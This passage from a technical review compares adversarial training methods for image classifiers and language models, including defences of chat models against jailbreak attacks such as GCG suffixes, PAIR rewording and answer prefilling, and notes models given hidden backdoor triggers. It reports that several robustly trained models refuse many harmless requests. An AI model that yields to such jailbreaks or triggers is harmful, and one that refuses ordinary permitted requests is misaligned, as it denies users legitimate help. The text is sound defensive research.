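PGD training also converged on random labels when it started with the clean loss alone and gradually shifted all the weight to the adversarial loss. The final objective in this schedule is the ordinary PGD objective, so a solution that fits the random labels exists for PGD training too. The two objectives therefore differ in whether training from scratch can reach such a solution.

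Dong and colleagues connect memorisation to robust overfitting. They argue that a label assigning probability 1 to one class may be too confident for a perturbed image near the boundary, and that the network memorises such labels late in training. In support, they found no robust overfitting when ε was small. They also found that the same training images tended to have a high loss under attack in two PGD-trained networks, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This shows that some images are consistently hard, but not that their labels are wrong.

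### Sensitivity and displacement: two comparisons from 2026

In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) measured which small changes to an image move a network's features most, for groups of CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks trained with ordinary loss, PGD, TRADES and MART. From the Jacobian J of the features with respect to the input, they computed the average of JᵀJ over many images, which gives the expected squared movement of the features for any small change. They restricted the changes to 32 kinds of smooth image deformation and picked those on which two groups of networks differed most.

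If such a difference is real, the chosen deformations should separate the groups on images and networks that played no part in choosing them. The separation scores on held-out images were:

| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary and PGD training | 0.99 |
| Ordinary training and TRADES | 1.22 |
| Ordinary training and MART | 1.14 |
| PGD training and TRADES | 0.28 |

Ordinary and robust networks differed about four times as much as PGD-trained and TRADES-trained networks did. TRADES and MART also differed slightly but reliably, while PGD training and MART differed little. That pattern fits the formulas, because MART uses the same attack as PGD training and, like it, has no separate clean loss. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani limit their claims to the deformations they chose, so the objectives might differ by a larger or smaller amount under changes to individual pixels.

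Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, compared three kinds of one-step training using 48 small networks and 1,000 MNIST training images. One used FGSM, and the other two scaled the gradient itself to length ε, one in the ℓ2 norm and one in the ℓ∞ norm. Ismalej et al. measured how far an attack moved the features, relative to the typical distance between clean images.

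Ismalej and colleagues tested each network on the attack it had trained with. The ℓ∞-scaled version lost the least accuracy, but it also had the largest average feature movement of the three at the higher perturbation limits, and FGSM training had the smallest. The researchers conclude that ranking defences by accuracy can give the opposite order to ranking them by feature stability.

Unequal attacks explain much of this reversal. For a gradient of (1, 0.1), FGSM moves both inputs by ε, while ℓ∞ scaling moves the second by only 0.1ε. At the same ε, an ordinary network lost 23.2 points of accuracy under FGSM but only 5.5 under the ℓ∞-scaled attack, as Ismalej and colleagues themselves report. With the same FGSM attack on every network, at the largest limit, the two measures agree:

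| Training | Accuracy lost | Relative feature movement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| ℓ∞-scaled gradient | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

The study doesn't include PGD training or TRADES, so it can't show whether those objectives differ in the same way. It does show that comparisons of feature measurements should use the same attack for every network, just as comparisons of accuracy should.

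### Input gradients and curvature

In the best-known finding from work that compares adversarial training only with ordinary training, the input gradients of PGD-trained networks followed edges and other visible features, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradients as images for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling.

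Tsipras and colleagues also attacked the networks with perturbation limits far above those used in training. On robust networks, the result often looked like a real example of another class, and blending it with the original gave a plausible sequence of images in between. They take this as further evidence against gradient masking, since following a misleading gradient wouldn't produce a meaningful picture. They call the experiments exploratory, and the evidence is again visual.

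The effect doesn't depend on one particular objective. Ross and Doshi-Velez found more interpretable gradients using only a gradient penalty, and other researchers saw recognisable perturbations in networks designed so that their output changes slowly. Helland and VanHoudnos's results suggest that the objective affects how strong the effect is, but they include no quantitative measurement that confirms the lower ranking of TRADES.

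The threat model also affects gradient maps. Earlier work found that training against ℓ∞ attacks makes them sparser, as the small-perturbation analysis predicts. Gong and colleagues argue that producing sparse maps through training is better than removing small values from an ordinary map afterwards. In their example, removing those values reduced a score for faithfulness to the original map by more than 82%.

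Curvature depends more clearly on the training objective, or at least on the number of attack steps, as linearity measurements by Qin and colleagues showed. Their accuracy figures are weak evidence that TRADES also gives a smoother loss surface than PGD training, but they don't measure curvature.

Low input curvature alone is weak evidence of accuracy on new images. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* compared several adversarially trained networks and found that those trained on random labels could have lower input curvature than those trained on true labels. Two measures based on the size of the weights failed in the same way. The flatness of the adversarial loss under changes to the weights was a more reliable guide to how well robustness generalised.

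### Similarity of clean and perturbed features

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the same images lie close together in two sets of features. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) used it to compare features of clean and attacked images. The two sets differed markedly in ordinary networks but were very similar in adversarially trained ones. This held for different learning schemes, including contrastive learning, which trains a network to match different views of the same image. Some of this similarity is expected, because adversarial training rewards similar outputs on clean and attacked images.

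Adversarial training also makes different architectures more alike. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) found that similarity between the layers of different models increased with the ε used in training. It used a version of CKA that compares each image with small variations of itself, which picks up fine detail that ordinary CKA can miss. Robust training may leave networks with fewer usable features, which would also help explain why networks trained with different objectives fail on the same images. Neither study isolates the effect of replacing PGD training with TRADES.

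### Confidence and calibration

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, answers it gives a probability of 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time. Ordinary deep networks tend to be overconfident. In 2022, Julia Grabinski and colleagues compared robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures and found that the robust ones were much less overconfident, even on clean images.

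That collection varies the dataset and training recipe along with the objective, so it doesn't show which objective produces the best calibration. The gradients of the KL term suggest that TRADES should lower clean confidence more than PGD training does, and that the difference should grow with β. Lower confidence doesn't always mean better calibration, because a network that is right 85% of the time with an average confidence of 60% is badly underconfident.

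Limiting confidence can also improve robustness. Dong and colleagues added a penalty on the squared distance between the network's prediction on an attacked image and a running average of its earlier predictions for that image. This keeps the network from making highly confident predictions on hard images late in training. For a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 without the penalty, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 47.74% at the best checkpoint to 41.84% at the end of training. With the penalty, it fell only from 50.59% to 49.62%.

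On SVHN the penalty helped TRADES most:

| Training on SVHN, best checkpoint | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 54.51% | 46.61% |
| PGD training with the penalty | 59.74% | 51.44% |
| TRADES | 59.50% | 40.36% |
| TRADES with the penalty | 59.81% | 51.45% |

Plain TRADES is five points more accurate than plain PGD training under PGD-10 but six points less accurate under AutoAttack. Its 19-point drop in accuracy from PGD-10 to AutoAttack looks like the gradient masking that Li and colleagues found on CIFAR-100. With the penalty, the drop shrinks to about eight points, and the two objectives become almost equally robust.

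### Shape, class balance and transfer

Ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, so they may classify a cat-shaped picture with elephant skin as an elephant. Tianyuan Zhang and Zhanxing Zhu reported in 2019 that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape. These networks classified images more accurately than ordinary ones when image processing destroyed texture but kept outlines, and less accurately when it cut the images into patches and shuffled them. Changing each pixel by a few levels can disturb fine texture more easily than a large outline, so the result is plausible for any objective with the same threat model. The experiments don't show how TRADES compares with PGD training.

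Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Han Xu and colleagues (2021) reported that a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 93% clean and 67% robust accuracy on automobiles, but only 65% and 17% on cats. Ordinary networks are also less accurate on cats, but adversarial training widens the gap. TRADES networks had large differences between classes too, so the imbalance isn't specific to PGD training. A comparison of fairness between PGD training and TRADES would have to match their overall accuracy, because changing β in TRADES also shifts the errors.

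Robust features can be useful for other tasks despite the loss of clean accuracy. Hadi Salman and colleagues (2020) trained ImageNet networks with PGD at several ℓ2 limits and then adapted them to other image datasets. The robust networks often did better on the new task than an ordinary network that was more accurate on ImageNet, and the best limit varied across datasets. Some robustness therefore seems to help transfer, but too much seems to hurt it. The experiments varied only the strength of PGD training, so they do not show whether TRADES features would transfer equally well.

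## Experiments on text and language models

An attack cannot change a word by a small amount, as it can a pixel value, so adversarial training for text works on the numbers inside the model. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. Later layers turn the embeddings into hidden activations. An attack that adds a small change δ to embeddings or activations can use gradients and projection just as PGD does on images.

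A perturbed embedding usually matches no token, so no typed text could produce it. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) accept this limitation because swapping real words can change a sentence's meaning, and only a human reader can check whether it did. They call an attacker who perturbs embeddings strictly stronger than one who edits text, but this is true only if the limit on δ is large enough. With a small ε, the nearest real word may lie outside the allowed set, so robustness to embedding changes doesn't guarantee robustness to text changes.

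People can look at an image changed by 8/255 and judge whether its label still applies. Changes in embedding space can't be checked by eye, and the scale of the embeddings differs between models. Researchers mostly choose ε by trying several values and keeping the one that works best, so ε is more a training setting than a description of an attacker.

### FreeLB: many steps against the label

FreeLB is a form of PGD training for models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which learn from large text collections and then go through fine-tuning, further training on a particular task. PGD training discards the weight gradients at intermediate attack steps and uses only the last point. FreeLB averages them:

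$$\min_\theta\ \frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p(x+\delta_t)\big)$$

Here x stands for the embeddings, δ₀ is random, and each later δ_t comes from one more attack step. The extra gradients take almost no computation because the attack has already run the network at those points. The average includes weak perturbations as well as strong ones.

If dropout switches off a new random set of units at each attack step, each step attacks a slightly different network. Using the same set throughout the attack raised RoBERTa's accuracy on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 87.1% to 88.1%.

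On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised the test score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the score of a combination of seven larger RoBERTa models from 88.5 to 88.8. These scores measure performance on unattacked text, which Zhu and colleagues wanted to improve.

They also measured how far a 2,000-step attack on the embeddings could raise the loss. FreeLB gave the smallest median rise on all three tasks. Plain PGD training was less consistent. On CoLA, which tests grammatical judgement, it scored slightly higher than ordinary training on clean sentences, but its median rise in loss was about 20 times as large.

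### SMART and ALUM: the TRADES penalty on embeddings

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, instead keep the clean loss and penalise changes in the model's own prediction:

$$\mathrm{CE}(y,p(x))+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta))+\mathrm{KL}(p(x+\delta)\,\|\,p(x))\big]$$

The SMART paper credits virtual adversarial training and TRADES with earlier versions of this penalty. Unlike TRADES, SMART sums the divergence in both directions, but this does little more than double the penalty when the change is small. In the worked logistic example, the two divergences are 0.0100 and 0.0103, so λ = 3 penalises that change about as much as β = 6 does in TRADES. The actual strength of the penalty still isn't comparable with that of TRADES on images, because SMART uses ε = 0.00001 and the divergence shrinks with the square of ε.

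SMART also has a proximal term that penalises the difference between the model's predictions on the same input before and after a weight update. TRADES instead compares predictions on a clean input and its perturbed version under the same weights.

Jiang and colleagues compared SMART with the results that Zhu and colleagues had published. In this selection, all scores are for RoBERTa-large on clean development data. They are accuracies in per cent, except for CoLA, where the score is a correlation multiplied by 100:

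| Training | MNLI (393,000 examples) | QQP (364,000) | QNLI (108,000) | CoLA (8,500) | RTE (2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2 | 92.2 | 94.7 | 68.0 | 86.6 |
| PGD training | 90.5 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 69.7 | 87.4 |
| FreeLB | 90.6 | 92.6 | 95.0 | 71.1 | 88.1 |
| SMART | 91.1 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 70.6 | 92.0 |

Every kind of adversarial training beat ordinary training on all five tasks. Jiang and colleagues say that SMART outperformed PGD training on all eight tasks they compared, but it scored 0.1 points lower on QQP. On another task, MRPC, they seem to have compared their own F1 score with an accuracy score.

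The proximal term also makes it hard to attribute SMART's lead to the divergence penalty. With BERT-base on RTE, ordinary fine-tuning scored 63.5%, the proximal term alone 70.8%, the divergence penalty alone 71.2%, and both together 71.2%, so either form of regularisation gave all or nearly all of the gain. On the much larger MNLI, the penalty helped more than the proximal term, with scores of 84.5%, 84.8%, 85.4% and 85.6% in the same order.

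In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) applied a similar objective to pre-training. Their method, ALUM, adds to the training loss α times the largest divergence found between the clean and perturbed predictions, with α = 10 in pre-training and 1 in fine-tuning. Like SMART, it uses a single attack step from a random start.

"Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models" preferred the model's own prediction to the label as a target because labels in pre-training are unreliable. BERT learns by guessing hidden words. If the hidden word in "the soup was ___" is "hot", "cold" would also fit. PGD training would push the perturbed prediction towards "hot" alone, while the divergence penalty lets the model keep assigning probability to both words.

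Liu and colleagues trained BERT normally for 500,000 steps and then with ALUM for another 500,000. The resulting model had an F1 score of 90.8 on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, compared with 88.5 for a model trained normally for all million steps. Training normally for about as much time as ALUM took raised the score to 89.6, so the extra computation explains roughly half of the gain.

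ALUM also helped on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. RoBERTa-large scored 49.7% in previous work and 57.0% after further pre-training with ALUM. SMART reached 57.1% with fine-tuning alone. The ANLI examples are fixed, and neither team searched for new text that would fool its own trained model, so these tests are closer to transfer attacks than to PGD-20 or AutoAttack.

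### Why clean accuracy rose

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on images, but it raised clean accuracy in these text experiments. This may be partly because many fine-tuning sets are small. SMART improved BERT-base by 7.7 points on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, but by only 1.1 on MNLI, which has 393,000. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy on images when data were scarce. Small datasets can't easily explain ALUM's gains from pre-training on all of English Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues suggest that unlabelled data helps, and that changes to embeddings may stay closer to natural inputs than changes to pixels do.

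The freedom to choose ε probably matters as well. An image researcher who must defend against changes of 8/255 has to accept any resulting loss of clean accuracy. Someone fine-tuning a language model for the best score on unperturbed text can make ε as small as they like, and at ε = 0 the method is ordinary training. The language-model results show that a little adversarial training can be a good regulariser, but not that a language model could withstand a serious attack without losing accuracy.

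### Continuous attacks on chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings that get an answer anyway. The aim of defending against these attacks is again robustness, but the inner step changes because the attacker wants a particular kind of wrong output. The training data therefore pair each harmful request x with a refusal r and a harmful answer h.

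R2D2, a method by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, searches for real text to append to each request, which takes thousands of runs of the model per example. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced this search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings. For Mistral-7B, they limited the change to 5% of the average size of a token's embedding. The inner step of their method, CAT, maximises the probability of the harmful answer. The outer step then minimises

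$$-\tfrac12\log p(r\,|\,x+\delta)+\tfrac12\log p(h\,|\,x+\delta)-\log p(y_u\,|\,x_u)$$

The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under attack. The last term, the ordinary loss on harmless conversations (x_u, y_u), keeps the model useful. Without it, a model can do well by refusing everything. The term for the harmful answer can come to dominate training because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues reduce that term's effect to almost nothing once its value is low enough.

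In TRADES, the clean loss and the robustness term apply to the same image, whereas in CAT they apply to different inputs, and the attack does not perturb harmless requests. The model trained with CAT may start refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Their other method, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations. Let u be how much the log-odds of refusing, rather than giving the harmful answer, have risen under attack compared with the original model without an attack. CAPO minimises

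$$\Big(u-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

where τ is a parameter that Xhonneux and colleagues call β, although it has nothing to do with the β of TRADES. At τ = 0.25 the target is u = 2, which means odds 7.4 times higher. Going further increases the loss, so the model has no reason to move far from the original.

They tested both methods against several attacks on real text, including GCG and PAIR. GCG optimises a string added to the request, and PAIR has another language model reword it repeatedly. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and all figures are percentages:

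| Model | Training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 69.4 | 97.5 | 25 | 40 |
| | CAT | 67.3 | 65 | 5 | 40 |
| | CAPO | 67.2 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 38.9 | 100 | 70 | 27.5 |
| | CAT | 38.3 | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| | CAPO | 37.5 | 100 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 54.3 | 100 | 87.5 | 90 |
| | CAT | 50.7 | 100 | 17.5 | 77.5 |

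Robustness to embedding changes clearly carried over to optimised strings. It carried over less reliably to rewording, which can change a request's embeddings by much more than ε allows. Each attack used only 40 requests, so a single request shifts the result by 2.5 percentage points and small differences mean little.

The loss of usefulness is also easy to miss, because standard MMLU tests leave out the chat formatting that marks a user's message. The model trained with R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU without this formatting, but answered only 42.5% of harmless requests with it. It refused to tell a story when commanded to, but did so when asked politely. It had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, as most of the harmful training examples were.

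*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the same combination of an adversarial loss and a usefulness loss for training on continuous attacks, and attributes the method's efficiency to the fast PGD search.

### Latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) let the attack change hidden activations too. They expected later layers to represent a request's meaning more abstractly, so that training there would affect the unwanted behaviour itself and not just particular wordings. The attack perturbs four layers, each with its own ℓ2 limit. It makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and the outer step trains the model to do the reverse. This is closer to a true min-max problem than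 CAT, because CAT's attack concerns only the harmful answer.

To preserve usefulness in Llama-3-8B, they penalised the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and the fine-tuned model on harmless conversations. This again compares two sets of weights, as SMART's proximal term does. Combined with embedding attacks, the method gave these results:

| Test | Original | Refusal training without perturbations | With embedding and latent attacks |
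|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success when the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

The attacks improved robustness but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. Plain refusal training accounts for much of the protection against GCG but none of the protection against PAIR. The last column combines both kinds of perturbation, so it doesn't show how much the latent attacks add.

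Another experiment better isolates the effect of the latent perturbations. Other researchers had given five models backdoors, which are hidden trigger phrases that switch off harmless behaviour. For one of these models, ordinary preference training without knowledge of the trigger raised a safety score from −12.9 to −8.7, while adding latent perturbations raised it to 2.7. The perturbations therefore helped against a trigger that training never included.

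### MixAT: continuous attacks around real text

*MixAT* (2025) keeps the loss used by CAT and changes the threat model. It first rewords a harmful request using persuasion strategies, then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version. If R(x) is the set of rewordings, the attack can reach

$$\{x'+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

A variant called DualAT trains on rewordings and on embedding changes separately, without combining them. The evaluation counts a request as broken if at least one of several attacks succeeds, as AutoAttack does for images. Usefulness tests include XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. For Zephyr-7B, the results were:

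| Training | MMLU | XSTest requests answered | Broken by at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.2% | 98.8% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 56.1% | 33.6% | 77.5% |
| CAT, retrained | 54.5% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| Latent attacks, KL term | 55.4% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Latent attacks, fine-tuning term | 22.9% | 38.4% | 52.5% |
| Rewordings only | 56.4% | 94.0% | 77.5% |
| DualAT | 56.1% | 47.2% | 22.5% |
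| MixAT | 55.8% | 74.0% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 55.9% | 56.4% | 7.5% |

These results clearly show the trade-off that was missing from the GLUE results. MMLU scores show little of it, but most of the more robust models refuse many harmless requests. MixAT is still better than CAT on every measure in the table, so it does more than trade usefulness for robustness. Adding GCG examples halves the number of broken requests but lowers the XSTest score by nearly 18 points, a trade-off similar to that of raising β on images. On Llama-3-8B, MixAT itself scored only 40.0% on XSTest, compared with 98.0% for the original model.

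The two versions of latent training differ in how they preserve usefulness, and neither did well. One was almost as easy to break as the original model. The other scored below 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing, so it was probably damaged. *MixAT* reports results from its own retraining of both versions, and better settings might have helped.

### Which relations hold for text

As on images, the gains depend on searching for damaging perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with the CAPO loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. With a single attack step it fell by 62.5 points, more than with ten steps, although the MMLU score also dropped slightly more. One-step training therefore seems workable at these perturbation limits. But they tested it only with GCG, and on images catastrophic overfitting showed up only under a many-step attack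 of the same kind as the training attack.

They also checked for gradient masking. Embedding attacks with no size limit broke every model, as they should if the gradients are informative. Across a few models, the loss under embedding attacks predicted the loss under GCG with a correlation of 0.99. The reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to four data points, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that embedding robustness can be used as a proxy for robustness to text attacks.

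Stronger adversarial training makes models more robust but less useful. Raising τ from 0 to 0.5 lowered GCG's final loss from 6.1 to 0.8, meaning the model became easier to attack, while the MMLU score rose from about 0.25 to 0.38. For ε, the main text of the same study reports that larger values make models more robust and less useful, but its appendix describes the opposite.

Training with attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class weakened adversarial logit pairing on images. For language models, however, Sheshadri and colleagues found that training with attacks aimed at a harmful answer protected as well as training with untargeted attacks against some attacks, and much better against others. A likely reason is that an untargeted attack can steer a model away from a particular refusal without making it produce anything harmful, since the model may just reword the refusal or output nonsense.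 Robey and colleagues described the same problem for ten-class images, where an attack can raise the loss without causing an error, but a language model has vastly more possible outputs.

None of these studies repeats the central comparison from images on text. That would require training the same language model with a label loss and with a TRADES penalty, tuning both equally, and attacking each with new text. The comparison between SMART and PGD training comes closest, but it lacks such attacks and SMART also has a proximal term, so the question remains open. The chat-model methods all train the perturbed model to give a specified answer. A TRADES-style alternative would penalise any change from the model's answer to the unperturbed request. It could also include harmless requests, so that small changes in wording wouldn't make the model refuse them.
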